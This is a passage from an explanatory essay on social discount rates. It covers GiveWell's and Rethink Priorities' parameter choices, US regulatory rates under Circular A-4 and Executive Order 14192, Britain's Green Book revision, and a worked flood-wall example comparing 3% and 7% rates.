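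The allowance for rising incomes is smaller than Ramsey's formula would give because GiveWell measures gains as percentages of income. At η = 1, a 10% rise in income benefits everyone equally, so no allowance is needed as people get richer. The allowance is therefore (η − 1) × g. GiveWell used an η of 1.59 for this allowance, but an η of 1 when it valued the income gains. Rethink Priorities recommended using the same value for both. If that value were 1, the allowance would disappear and the whole rate would fall to 2.3%.

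This technical choice matters far more than the recommended increase. A benefit forty years away keeps 21% of its weight at a discount rate of 4.0% and 19% at 4.3%, but 40% at 2.3%. The choice could determine whether a programme that improves children's health, and so their adult earnings, looks better than one that hands out cash today.

GiveWell assumed that recipients' incomes would grow by 3% a year, so a dollar given later produces a smaller percentage gain. A donor who accepts all of GiveWell's inputs and plans to give cash should therefore invest first only if the return is above about 7%. With η at 1 throughout, the threshold is about 5.4%, almost exactly the long-run median return that Dickens reports. On these assumptions, waiting is at best about as good as giving now.

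The 4.0% doesn't include the recipients' own impatience. Rethink Priorities looked at estimates of individuals' time preferences but found them noisy, implausibly high and so of little use. It kept pure time preference at zero because most philosophers favour zero and it was the most common answer in a large survey of experts. The noise is a good reason not to take a number from the estimates, but it doesn't support zero over any other number. GiveWell's zero is a moral judgement about how to weigh later welfare, and it needs more defence when the early and late benefits go to the same person.

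Rethink Priorities also quotes a suggestion by Dhaliwal and colleagues that funders use two discount rates. Costs should be discounted at the rate of return on investment, because a funder who postpones spending for a year can invest the money in the meantime. Benefits should be discounted at the rate at which the programme's users would trade this year's services for next year's. J-PAL, the research network they were writing for, nevertheless used the rate of return for both.

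### The rates governments use

Governments disagree about whether a public rate should follow investment returns or time preference. Under the United States' 2003 rules for judging regulations, known as Circular A-4, agencies were to use both 3% and 7%. The lower rate represented how people trade present against future consumption, and the higher one the average pre-tax return on private capital. According to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, a 2023 revision dropped the 7% in light of newer economic research and set a rate of 2.0%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in the second half of the next century. The United States has recently moved back towards returns.

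In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the revision and brought back the 2003 version, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes. The order also requires agencies to offset the cost of new regulations. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, discounts these costs and savings at 7%, so a yearly cost of $200 million that starts in 2027 counts as $163 million in 2024 terms. Its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* argues that either costs or savings may come first, so the rate doesn't systematically favour one over the other. That may be true of the totals, but a 7% rate still favours any rule whose savings come early and whose costs come late.

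The US government uses other discount rates for other decisions. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) set a rate of 3.25% for federal water projects. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, publishes separate rates for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, and says these rates don't apply to regulations or public investment.

Britain moved in the opposite direction in 2003, when the Treasury stopped basing its rate on what money could earn in the private sector and switched to time preference. HM Treasury used 3.5% for the first thirty years, 3.0% up to year 75 and 2.5% after that. In September 2026 it announced that it would cut the headline rate to 3%. Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury wanted to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing" by putting more weight on benefits that take years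 to arrive. The change took effect on 28 October 2026 in *The Green Book* (2013), the Treasury's manual for appraising spending. According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to look at the rate again every five years.

Freeman and Groom recommended keeping pure time preference at 0.5%, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the government has become less impatient on its citizens' behalf. Their 2% rate for safe benefits was also close to the market rate, as long-dated British government bonds were paying about 2.2% above inflation in June 2026. The welfare-based and market-based approaches differed more on how much to add for risk. For a typical project, a welfare-based calculation supported adding about 0.5% and market returns supported about 1.9%. Freeman and Groom settled on 1%.

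They recommended a much lower rate, 1.5%, for projects such as pandemic preparedness, which help most when society is in trouble. A pound is worth more to people in a bad year, so a project whose benefits come in bad years can be worth funding even if its average return is low. Ramsey's formula uses the same reasoning about poorer recipients to compare earlier and later periods, while here it is used to compare good and bad futures.

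The table shows how much a benefit thirty years away counts at each of these rates.

| Use | Yearly rate | Weight after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| US regulation, 2003 rules reinstated in 2025 | 3% and 7% | 41% and 13% |
| US regulation, 2023 rules | 2% | 55% |
| US federal water projects, 2026 | 3.25% | 38% |
| British public spending, before the change | 3.5% | 36% |
| British public spending, since October 2026 | 3% | 41% |

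The 7% rate is the hardest to justify to the people who would benefit later. Suppose a flood wall costs $100 million today and will prevent $1 billion of damage in forty years. Discounted at 3%, the benefit is worth $307 million today, so the government should build the wall. At 7% it is worth only $67 million, so the government should not. The argument for refusing is that $100 million invested at 7% would grow to about $1.5 billion, which is more than the damage. That is a good reason if someone will invest the money and pay the proceeds to the people who get flooded, but not if taxpayers keep the money and spend it, because the flood victims would then have no wall and no compensation from the fund.
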